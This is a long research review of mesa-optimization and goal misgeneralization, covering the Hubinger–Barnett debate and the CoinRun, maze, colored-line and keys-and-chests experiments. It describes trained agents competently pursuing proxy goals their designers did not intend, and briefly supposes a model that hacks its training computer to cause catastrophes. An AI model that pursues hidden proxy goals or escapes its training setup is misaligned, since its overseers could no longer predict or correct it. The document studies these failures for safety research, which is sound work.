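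This is the same problem as the bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues had used to show that an objective inferred from behavior can be empty. But Hubinger thought that researchers could look for the objective inside the network instead of inferring it from behavior. He expected them to find the switch and understand it fairly easily, since a switch statement isn't complicated, and thought that most of the hard work would still be in understanding the optimization. He was more concerned about an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own search, as seems to happen in humans. Barnett doubted that the switch would stay simple, and thought that a tool built to find one well-defined objective would fail on nested conditions inside complicated loops.

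Hubinger eventually wrote that he didn't feel Barnett was really understanding him, and they agreed to continue by video call. They may have had different agents in mind. Hubinger's reply fits the agent with the powerful routines, where something searches and the switch only selects what it searches for. The original lander has only a switch, so calling that optimization would mean dropping search from the 2019 definition, as Barnett wanted.

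### Does dangerous competence need search?

Hubinger's second reply doesn't depend on how one classifies the lander. He accepted that simple agents like it can keep their capabilities while pursuing the wrong objective. But he thought that without optimization, an agent's capabilities wouldn't be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this too. As the cliff illustrates, a policy that can only steer straight at its target is unlikely to get past obstacles meant to stop it.

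The commenter who had objected to the Paris example also appealed to evolution, asking why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked equally well in complex environments. Given his view of how people decide, Barnett could have replied that humans largely do rely on such heuristics.

Abram Demski had complained on other grounds that the 2019 paper covered only part of the subject. His essay *Selection vs Control* splits optimization into two clusters, selection and control, and notes that the paper explicitly excluded control. A selection process evaluates several candidates and returns the best. A controller steers toward a result without first trying alternatives, which describes the lander fairly well. In the discussion that followed, Mikulik guessed that controllers would be enough for tasks that need only simple policies, but that harder tasks would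 need some kind of search. He wasn't sure the evidence supported this, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without any search built into their design. A commenter suggested, with low confidence, that a learned controller is less likely than a mesa-optimizer to behave coherently in unfamiliar situations. The commenter added that coherent controllers might still appear, and that a version of the alignment problem would then apply to them.

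Hubinger expected training to produce search, partly because a search with an objective is fairly simple. A later essay, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, accepts that this argument has some force when looking for the shortest program that does the job. But it argues that the argument is much weaker for deep learning, where the amount of computation is fixed and gradient descent doesn't strongly favor short descriptions. The essay concludes that search is much less likely than people commonly believe, though it acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of programs gradient descent favors in realistic environments.

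At least one trained network, the one that plays Sokoban, came close to search without anyone building it in.

### Three prisoners

Steven Byrnes objected to Barnett's argument about humans with a story about prison design that compares three prisoners. Alice eats, sleeps and makes friends only so far as it helps her break out, and she spends every free moment planning her escape. Carol reads, exercises and complains about the weather. She would walk out through an open door, but she isn't looking for one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards, exploring the grounds, and thinking hard in his cell before bed about how to get out.

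Bob's personality resembles Carol's, but for the purpose of designing the prison he belongs with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Bob will work out a way to make all five fail at once. Alice would find a way sooner, but Byrnes considers that a difference of degree.

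He concluded that explicit optimization for a bad goal matters if it explains any appreciable part of a system's behavior, even if it doesn't explain all of it. This is a good answer to the claim that people can't be mesa-optimizers because they act mostly out of habit. It also gives some support to Hubinger's second reply, because Bob and Carol differ only by an hour of searching for plans.

Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization with Vikrant Varma, thought that Byrnes and Barnett didn't really disagree. He said the argument for risk is that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not, using "objective" in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance. That can happen to Bob even if he is a mesa-optimizer for only an hour a day.

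Shah still thought the definition mattered, because people design remedies to fit it. Researchers who expect every dangerous system to be a mesa-optimizer may build tools to find the mesa-objective in a network's weights and check it. He didn't think such tools would work on a system like Bob.

### Two claims under one name

Mikulik had sympathy for Barnett's complaint, and said in hindsight that the 2019 analysis could have taken a broader view. He also thought Barnett was about to throw away too much. The idea of mesa-optimization, as he saw it, combines two claims:

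- *Optimisers*: agents are well described as optimizers.
- *Mesa≠Base*: whatever the right way to describe agents is, their own goals are in general distinct from the reward that training selected them for.

He was happy to drop the first, but the second was the one he cared about, and he regretted that the terminology had mixed the two. The second requires only a distinction between a system's goal and the criterion used to select it, and he found it hard to imagine an account of goals that wouldn't allow that. Humans fit it whether or not they search, because evolution selected them for one thing and they want others.

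The lander fits this scheme fairly well. Training selected it for landing between the flags, but it pursues red ground, in whatever thin sense it pursues anything.

Barnett replied that the fix was easy. If "mesa-optimizer" meant a network that we interpret as having goals, the second claim would follow without any mention of search. Mikulik didn't want to tie the term to the intentional stance either. He thought goals were more than an interpreter's choice, because neuroscientists can study how they work in the brain and we experience our own directly. He wanted a word for the gap that didn't depend on a theory of what goals are. He thought "optimisation" came with too many theoretical assumptions, but talk of goals did not.

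He had defended looking inside the agent in an earlier exchange with Tom Everitt, another AI safety researcher. Everitt, citing Dennett, doubted that the difference between the mesa-objective and the behavioral objective mattered. A tree behaves as if it were trying to soak up sunlight, and that description is useful whether or not the tree does any search. Everitt also questioned the assumption that an internal objective better predicts behavior in new situations. An agent might plan with a model of the world learned in training. If that model is wrong about the new situation, the agent's plans will go wrong too, and knowing its objective won't tell us what it will do.

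Mikulik answered that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective works only up to a point. If we know that a system internally evaluates options by some standard, we can at least expect the description to fail where that evaluation is poorly connected to the rest of the system, as in Everitt's planner with the bad model. If we know only that a system looks as if it optimizes something, we don't know why the description works, so we can't tell when it will fail. The lander supports his argument, since only someone who knows about the three checks would foresee the crash into the cliff.

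Shah then described three possible worries, from most general to most specific. The first is that the trained system does something arbitrarily bad in a new situation. The second is that it does so in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and the goal we would assign to it under the intentional stance differs from the training objective. The third is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah worried about the second. He thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the third, and he wanted people to test their proposed solutions against the second instead.

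Mikulik basically agreed. He confessed that he usually meant the middle case himself when he said "mesa-optimiser", although the strict definition didn't allow it.

### Objectives or generalization

By 2021 the vocabulary was confusing people because some used "inner alignment" only for failures of mesa-optimizers, while others used it for any agent that competently did the wrong thing. In June 2021, a month after the first preprint on their experiments, Koch and Langosco published a separate discussion of the terms that distinguished two ways of dividing up the problem.

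In Hubinger and colleagues' objective-focused approach, the designers first find a training objective that would be right if a model pursued it perfectly everywhere, then make sure the model's own objective matches it. In Shah's generalization-focused approach, the designers find a training objective that produces good behavior in training, then make sure the model behaves acceptably in situations outside training.

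The warehouse robot that delivers parcels to the lamp fails the second step on either approach. But the objective-focused approach requires showing that the robot's objective is the lamp and not the table. The generalization-focused approach requires predicting what the robot will do when the lamp and the table are in different places, which is possible without a theory of its objective.

Koch and Langosco had several doubts about framing the whole problem in terms of objectives. An objective inferred from everything the model would ever do is likely to just restate the policy, while a limited record of behavior fits many objectives, which imply different behavior in exactly the new situations that matter. Correcting for the model's errors and biases is also difficult, because it is very unclear what would count as a bias rather than an odd preference. And a powerful system might run on a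 complicated mix of heuristics, in which case looking for its objective wouldn't help much in predicting its behavior. They still considered the approach useful for models that plan flexibly toward internally represented goals, provided that researchers can learn to read those goals.

Much of the case for dropping search goes back to Shah, who strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach. He warned his newsletter's readers not to treat his agreement with Koch and Langosco as independent support, since they had taken the approach partly from his presentations and comments. He had given a similar warning about Barnett's first post, which Barnett wrote right after talking with him.

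The generalization-focused approach also leaves some questions unresolved. One commenter asked for an example of a capability failure that one couldn't also describe as an objective failure. A robot that turns in circles, for instance, could have the objective of turning in circles. Koch and Langosco concede that no technical line separates the two, and place failures on a spectrum from incompetence to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. They think the ends differ enough to be worth naming, mainly because a competent agent can do much more damage. Another commenter asked about a model that hacks the computer it is training on and starts causing catastrophes over the internet. It isn't obvious how to classify this case, because the approach treats bad behavior during training and bad behavior afterward as separate problems.

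### What the authors gained

Koch and Langosco kept the word "objective" but used it in the behavioral, intentional-stance sense. They chose the label "objective robustness" partly because many readers associated inner misalignment with mesa-optimizers and might have mistaken their experiments for the first demonstration of mesa-optimization, which they wrote was not the case. Their experiments showed agents competently going to the wrong place, which an agent as simple as Barnett's lander could do. Before anyone had run the keys-and-chests game, Mikulik had similarly said that a failure there would be a good demonstration of inner misalignment but wouldn't automatically be an example of a mesa-optimizer.

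The broader machine learning community already knew that trained models often fail when conditions change, and had its own research on robustness. Koch and Langosco hoped clearer terms would help connect that research with alignment researchers' concerns. Someone who has never heard of a mesa-optimizer can understand that a model might keep its skills under distribution shift but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

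The behavioral definition also made the failure much easier to test for, because researchers don't have to label the network's channels first. The result holds whether the agent plans its route or runs three checks in a loop, so a designer can't use it to find out which of the two needs fixing.

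## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

The first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to run and jump past lava, saws and monsters to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. A program generates far more levels than the agent could memorize, and in the standard game it always puts the coin at the far right.

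Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agent's network was feedforward, meaning that it computed each action from the current image alone. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin in each level to a random spot that the agent could reach.

The agent mostly ran past the coin. It dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles as before, carried on to the right end of the level, and collected the coin only by accidentally bumping into it. To check that this wasn't a quirk of their own training run, Jack Koch (who posts online as jbkjr) and Lauro Langosco put a CoinRun agent trained and published by other researchers into the same levels. They report that it ran past the coin too (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective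 Robustness Failures*).

Koch and colleagues consider the objection that the test is unfair because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the agent had no way to learn which of the two mattered. They reply that this is what makes the problem hard, because more realistic environments probably contain many such coincidences. The objection is correct that the agent made no mistake by the standard of its training. Running right is wrong only relative to what the designers intended, and they had never expressed the difference.

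But the agent could have learned to go for the coin, which would have earned just as much. Koch and colleagues suspect that it learned to go right because that is simpler to act on. An agent that goes right has to deal with whatever is in front of it, whereas an agent that seeks the coin also has to find a small yellow object and work out how to reach it. They also expect agents to favor proxies that give more frequent feedback than the true reward. That would fit CoinRun too, since the agent makes progress to the right at almost every step but touches a coin once per level. These guesses are plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to test them.

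### How thoroughly does it ignore the coin?

An agent that runs to the right through a level will hit many coins by accident. To find out whether it responds to the coins at all, we need to compare how many it collects with how many it would collect if it couldn't see them. Three groups have made some version of this comparison, and their results differ slightly.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues used levels with an invisible coin to compare how often the agent missed the coin with how often a policy blind to the coin would miss it. The agent missed somewhat less often, so the visible coin seems to have had a small effect on where the agent went, even though the agent usually went past it.

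Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that did have a memory. They trained the agent from ten random starting points and tested each trained version on 1,000 episodes. The agent also ran to the end of the level, and it earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. They conclude that it got its coins by running into them at random. The comparison is clean because the agent is equally skilled at jumping and dodging in both conditions, and only the coin's visibility changes. It is also better evidence than the paper's videos, which Shah and colleagues describe as cherry-picked.

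Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test, in *CoinRun*. They followed the original training recipe and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude baseline policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time.

With 50,000 levels, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 3.63 percentage points, so the trained agent does collect more coins than the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues think this may be only because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it survives to pass more coins. They are probably right, but their comparison can't establish this because the baseline lacks both the agent's skill and its view of the coin, and either difference could explain the gap. They had to look at individual levels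 to support their explanation. In one, the agent reaches the right wall and jumps against it indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

We also can't compare these percentages with the original ones. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines, and thought the newer scoring method was reasonable.

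Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method for fixing the failure, which is a reason to read their comparisons with caution. But the method is a useful reference point because it produced an agent that goes for the coin. The agent collected images from 50 of the new levels without any reward, and the method used them to form two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training. One was reaching the right side, and the other was getting the coin. A person then looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. After another 100,000 steps of training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses got it in 65.42%.

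Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than fourfold improvement because they count only the coins above the baseline. In total, the improved agent collected about a fifth more coins than the standard one. The standard agent covers less than a quarter of the 16.2-point gap between the crude baseline and the coin-seeking agent. Even if its entire gain over the baseline came from noticing the coin, which it surely doesn't, the coin would be a minor influence on its route.

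### A few displaced coins

To find out how stable the failure was, Koch and colleagues trained more agents in environments that placed the coin at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time and at the right end otherwise. They then tested all of these agents with the coin always placed at random, and counted how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level.

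The second kind of failure became less common as the training coins became more varied. Adam Shimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, pointed out that randomizing just 2% of the coins cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that the first kind became more common. He guessed that the agent learns from a few displaced coins that it has to do something more complicated than go right, but doesn't get enough practice to do it well.

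If he is right, some of the agents that died were trying to do what their designers wanted. An agent that turns toward the coin and falls into the lava counts as a capability failure, while one that runs past the coin counts as a goal failure. This distinction makes sense, but it means that a drop in goal misgeneralization doesn't produce an equal rise in the number of coins collected.

It is surprising that 2% was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), contains a theorem that shows why. The theorem concerns levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. Suppose that such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and that the best possible return in any level is 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere can lose at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so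 its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then a policy that follows the proxy perfectly can pass training, and it will do badly after deployment if most levels there are of the kind that was rare in training.

For CoinRun, $\alpha$ is at most 0.02 when 2% of the coins are random. The actual loss is smaller, because an agent that runs right gets many of those coins anyway. If it gets 59% of them, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, then ignoring the coin loses it at most 41% of 2%, or about 0.8% of the total reward. By the theorem, a proxy-following policy could easily survive training with so small a loss, but a real learning algorithm may not settle on one. In this case training removed most of the failures, so it was apparently sensitive to a loss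 of less than 1%.

Shah and colleagues instead kept the training coins near the end of the level but spread them over the last 20%, in steps of a tenth of the level's length. This should leave the coin short of the end in about two levels out of three. An agent trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, even far outside its training range. So the designers only had to stop the coin from always being at the end of the level, and didn't need to train the agent on every possible position.

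This fix is easy for someone who already knows which coincidence to break. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing this, in which an adversary picks the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent only runs right, the adversary would keep choosing levels with the coin somewhere else until the agent learned to go there. They prove that this works if the training is good enough, and found that existing versions of the method helped in simple gridworlds but didn't always prevent the failure. The designers must also be able to generate levels that break the coincidence and reward the agent correctly on them.

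### Through the wall

The descriptions "goes right" and "goes to the end wall" predict the same behavior in every ordinary level, because the wall stops the agent. Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable to test which description fit. An agent that aimed for the wall should stay there, or come back after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

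One output of the same agent's network, the critic, did single out the wall. The agent was an actor-critic system, which has two outputs that share most of a network. The actor chooses the next action. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action was better or worse than expected. When the agent plays, the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates, so its actions can be inconsistent with them.

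To see what affected the critic's estimates, Koch and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. With the permeable wall, the estimate in a typical episode peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor continued through the wall.

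The goal we would infer from the actor is to move right, and the one we would infer from the critic is to be at the wall, but the designers wanted neither. Koch and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They think the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, so an actor could go wrong even if its critic had learned the true values.

Under a behavioral definition, the actor determines the agent's goal, because only the actor moves the agent. Looking inside the network for its goal could mislead here, because the critic outputs an explicit number for how good each situation is and so looks like an obvious place to find an objective. Someone who took that objective for the agent's goal would predict that the agent stops at the wall, and would be wrong 114 times out of 114. The 2019 criterion avoids this mistake because it counts only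 an objective that an internal search actually uses, and there is no sign that anything in this agent searches using the critic.

It may also be misleading to describe the critic as having a goal, because a critic makes forecasts. In training, an agent near the end wall was always about to get a coin, so a high estimate there was correct. With the coin gone, the estimate is wrong. As with Barnett's lander, one could describe this as either a false belief or a different goal. For the critic, a false belief seems the better description, because training shaped it to predict reward.

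In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent never got past the wall and no reward ever depended on what it would do there. Its behavior beyond the wall was therefore an extrapolation. Of the three descriptions Koch and colleagues compared, "moves right" fits that behavior best, but there are other candidates, such as "moves away from where it started". A mirrored level, with the agent starting on the right, would tell these two apart.

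### Looking for the coin inside the network

The agent might still detect the coin without acting on it. jbkjr and Langosco had some reason to expect this from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent. Their tools appeared to show that the agent valued the coin. They identified features in its network, which are patterns of activity that each respond to a particular kind of image, and one of these seemed to detect coins. This same published agent also ran past the coin when jbkjr and Langosco moved it.

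jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer added to the critic's estimate. When they recomputed the features, no single one picked out coins. Several responded to images that contained coins together with something else, such as a saw or colored ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network was somehow sensitive to the coin, and the way it detected coins seemed to depend on their surroundings, but the researchers couldn't tell exactly how.

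Hilton replied in the comments. He had no doubt about the behavior, and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But he saw several problems with the feature analysis:

- There are two slightly different versions of CoinRun. The published agent had trained on the original, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version that lacks some gray squares in the corner of the screen. Part of what looked like an effect of moving the coin could have come from the change in graphics.
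- jbkjr and Langosco had used the new levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much each contributed to the critic's estimate. A coin feature could still contribute something and yet be too weak to make the selection.
- If the coin feature did matter less in the new levels, this could be because the early part of the network no longer responded to the coin, or because the later part gave the response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably some of both.
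- The tools illustrate a feature with the images that activate it most. A feature that gives coins only a small weight may still have coins in most of its pictures. His own article had a similar problem with a feature that seemed to be about saws but often responded to platforms without any.

The first two points alone make the 2021 comparison unreliable evidence of how moving the coin affects the network. jbkjr and Langosco got a clearer result by following the critic's estimate through one episode, where it rose far more when the right wall came into view than when the coin did. Shimi asked whether they had tried this with more than one episode, and the 950 images in the 2022 paper largely resolve that question. The 2022 paper also maps which pixels influence the critic, and the end wall stands out at least as much as the coin. Koch and colleagues caution that the direction of an effect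 is often hard to interpret, since saws sometimes appear to raise the estimate, and that the coin may still matter somewhat.

Later experiments give stronger evidence that the agent barely registers the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and let it hand control to a second agent, which had trained with moved coins, when it was unsure what to do. If the first agent noticed that a coin was in an odd place, it would probably become less certain there, but it rarely did. It asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

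Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the level always ended at that point in training, so the agent never had to choose an action at the wall with no coin. It would be uncertain there even if it had not detected that the coin was missing.

They then trained two systems directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when the helper should take over. One received the game screen as input and called the helper 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its network. It called the helper less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time, against 13.4% when it was absent) and seemed to rely on ledges, where the coin often is. Both systems did very well. If the coin had been easy to read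 from the agent's features, the second system would presumably have used it, so Trinh and colleagues think those features don't capture the coin at all.

This evidence is good but indirect. Asking for help at ledges worked well, so the second system may not have learned anything subtler, even if a faint trace of the coin was there. A probe like the ones researchers used on the Sokoban network would be a more direct test. The finding also doesn't necessarily conflict with Hilton's coin feature. He studied a different agent, and a network could detect coins in its early layers and discard the information before the last ones, since navigation in training never depended on the coin.

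### Which claims hold up

The table grades the main claims that people make about the agent.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| It stays competent when the coin moves | Strong, with the same result from several teams and two learning algorithms |
| "Moves right" predicts its path better than "gets the coin" | Strong |
| "Moves right" predicts its path better than "goes to the end wall" | Good, but from a single experiment |
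| The coin has no effect on it | Mixed; any effect is small |
| It represents the end of the level as its goal | Weak; the critic favors the wall, but the actor doesn't follow the critic |
| It wants to reach the end of the level, or plans to | None |

The first claim depends on what we count as a competence. Koch and Langosco granted in 2021 that their results also fit another description, in which the agent never learned the general capability of pursuing coins and so lacks a skill rather than having the wrong goal. They found it more natural to say that the agent had learned a robust ability to get through levels but the wrong objective.

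Both descriptions fit every run, but the second is more useful. The first, "never learned to pursue coins", leaves open what the agent does instead and would fit an agent that stood still equally well. There is also some evidence that little skill was missing. Armstrong and colleagues' agent learned to go for the coin with 100,000 extra training steps, a two-thousandth of the 200 million it had already had. It would be odd to call that learning a whole new capability, because most of what an agent needs to collect a displaced coin is the running and jumping it could already do.

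But none of this shows that "moves right" is a goal in any richer sense than the lander's tendency to move toward red ground. A rule that presses right and jumps when something is in the way would produce much of the same behavior. The goal description is still justified in Dennett's terms, because observers could use it to predict what the agent would do at a permeable wall, and neither of the other two descriptions gave the correct prediction.

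Later retellings often go further. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent "in fact learns 'go to the end of the level'". This is fine as shorthand for what the agent does in an ordinary level, and Koch and colleagues used the same phrase, but the permeable wall counts against it as a literal claim. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, calling studies of this kind the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". But running right was not spontaneous, because the agent was repeatedly rewarded for reaching the right end of a level during 200 million steps of training. The surprising result was that it kept running right when the coin moved.

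Koch and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization, though they allow in a footnote that goal misgeneralization might count as misaligned mesa-optimization if the term were defined broadly enough. The network's design gives little reason to suspect a search. It has no memory, so it can't build up a plan over several steps as the Sokoban network does, and would have to work out any plan afresh from each image. That may be possible, but nothing in the agent's behavior requires it to plan.

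### After 2024

These results come from small networks trained from scratch on one game, and no one seems to have done a major new run of the moved-coin test since Trinh and colleagues in 2024. Researchers still use CoinRun, but for other questions. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes training 3,000 agents on 20 levels each to predict from a network's weights how well its skills would carry over to 500 new levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what five kinds of agent attend to after a million steps on 10 levels. Agents trained on so few levels may not learn the general skills that a test of their goals would require.

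A goal attributed on the basis of behavior is useful only if it keeps predicting well in untried situations, and two or three tests of one CoinRun agent could hardly show whether it does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a much larger scale in simple mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and color, some with one target and some with two in succession. Then they put every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

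If an agent's choices are coherent, it should be possible to give each object a single score and predict all the choices from the scores. Brown and Young used the rule

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores picked the object that the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

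The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though they had only ever been rewarded for reaching one object at a time and could have behaved erratically when faced with two unfamiliar ones. This consistency supports describing such agents by what they appear to prefer, at least in mazes like these. The preferences also depended on an agent's whole training history, because a preference for the features of its first target often persisted after it had trained on a second.

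## The maze agents, tested from outside and examined inside

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained agents in mazes. In one game, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The game generates a new maze for each episode and normally puts the cheese at a random spot. The researchers instead kept it in the upper right corner of every training maze, an idea they took from Hubinger. When they later put the cheese at random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

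The maze agent's behavior resembles the CoinRun agent's, and jbkjr and Langosco guessed in 2021 that both had learned a proxy that was simple to act on. Adam Shimi objected in the comments that finding the top right corner seems much more complex than always moving right. His objection is reasonable, because a mouse that only pressed up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. A mouse that reaches the corner of an unfamiliar maze must somehow take the walls into account.

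Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the upper right of the maze, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since a mouse that simply went to the corner would often have missed the cheese in training with the larger regions. However, a mouse that first headed for the upper right and then looked for the cheese would still have done well.

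### A yellow gem or a red line

In both of these games, the agent could follow either an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues built another maze game in which the agent could not find the reward by going to a particular place. The reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, and at test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. In 102 trials, not counting mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so this was a clear preference. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem also chose a yellow star over a red gem.

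Training did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow objects, so whether the agent failed depends on what its designers intended. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines. If the designers had wanted yellow objects, the same run would have been a success.

The agent seemed to prefer color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test this description in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed two flaws in the original game. Shrinking the screen to the agent's 64-by-64 image made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows. They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colors, which cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours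 to 40 minutes.

Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between runs, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

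The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one and get the same reward. Against a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green grid. Given a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green grid would go for the gem because it can't detect the line, and we would say that it prefers color. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent can detect both, and the line looks the same in the green grid as it did in training. If the agent picks the line, we would say that it prefers shape.

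Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. Those that favored the green line also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which the researchers thought was less than it should be. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

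Langosco and colleagues reported that their result held across several random seeds, and it mostly did in the red line test. But agents that behaved alike on that test behaved differently on the next one. Repeating a test with new seeds shows how reliable a behavior is, but not that the agents share a goal.

### All the keys, then all the chests

The third game has no perfect proxy. It comes from a proposal Matthew Barnett made in the forum debate about mesa-optimizers. The agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests, picks up any key it comes across, and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, and at test time the ratio is reversed.

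Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown there, with chests still unopened. They describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This worked well in training because keys were scarce and there was nearly always a chest to open with them. Picking up keys also gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

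Shimi suggested another reading, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent went on to open all the chests in the episodes where it didn't get stuck on its inventory. The question matters because the inventory episodes fit both readings. If the agent treats the keys on display as keys it still has to collect, it never finishes collecting, so an agent with Shimi's two-stage goal would also never get to the chests. There is some evidence against a strict version of his reading, because the agent collected all the keys before opening the *last* chest, which suggests that it had opened others while there were still keys to find.

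There is at least one more candidate. The agent might seek chests but act as if keys were still scarce, much as Barnett's lander might have mistaken a crater for a landing pad. Three further tests would separate the candidates. In each, the experimenters should hide the inventory display so that it can't distract the agent.

| Test | Keys are the goal | All keys, then all chests | Chests are the goal, keys seem scarce |
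|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds a key next to a chest, with other keys still in the maze | Has no special reason to stop | Leaves the chest for later | Opens the chest |
| No keys left to collect, several chests unopened | Wanders, and opens a chest now and then | Goes from chest to chest | Goes from chest to chest |
| Many keys and no chests | Collects the keys | Collects the keys | Has no reason to collect them |

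A real network might do something else in all three. But the table shows why "it hoards keys" doesn't identify the agent's goal. The description is true, but it fits at least three goals that would lead to different behavior in levels that take only minutes to build. Langosco and colleagues grant that other objectives might explain the behavior in all of their experiments, and consider it enough to have shown that a plausible proxy exists.

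The inventory episodes are also hard to classify as one kind of failure or the other. An agent that spends hundreds of steps trying to reach a spot outside the maze isn't using its skills to get anything. We can call this competent pursuit of keys only because the agent does well in the rest of the level.

### Inside a maze network

Researchers can narrow down an agent's candidate goals from outside by testing it on enough levels, and they can also look for the goal inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their comparison of cheese regions. They chose a network trained with the cheese always in the top right five-by-five region, not the one trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. It has 3.5 million parameters and computes each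 move from the current image.

Mini and colleagues first tested the agent's behavior. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top right corner usually overlap at first, then split at a square the researchers call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

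This agent usually gets the cheese. When it doesn't, it mostly heads for the top right, though in some mazes it ends up at neither. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. The model was 82.4% accurate. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removed a bit more than a third of the errors. The larger any of these distances was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

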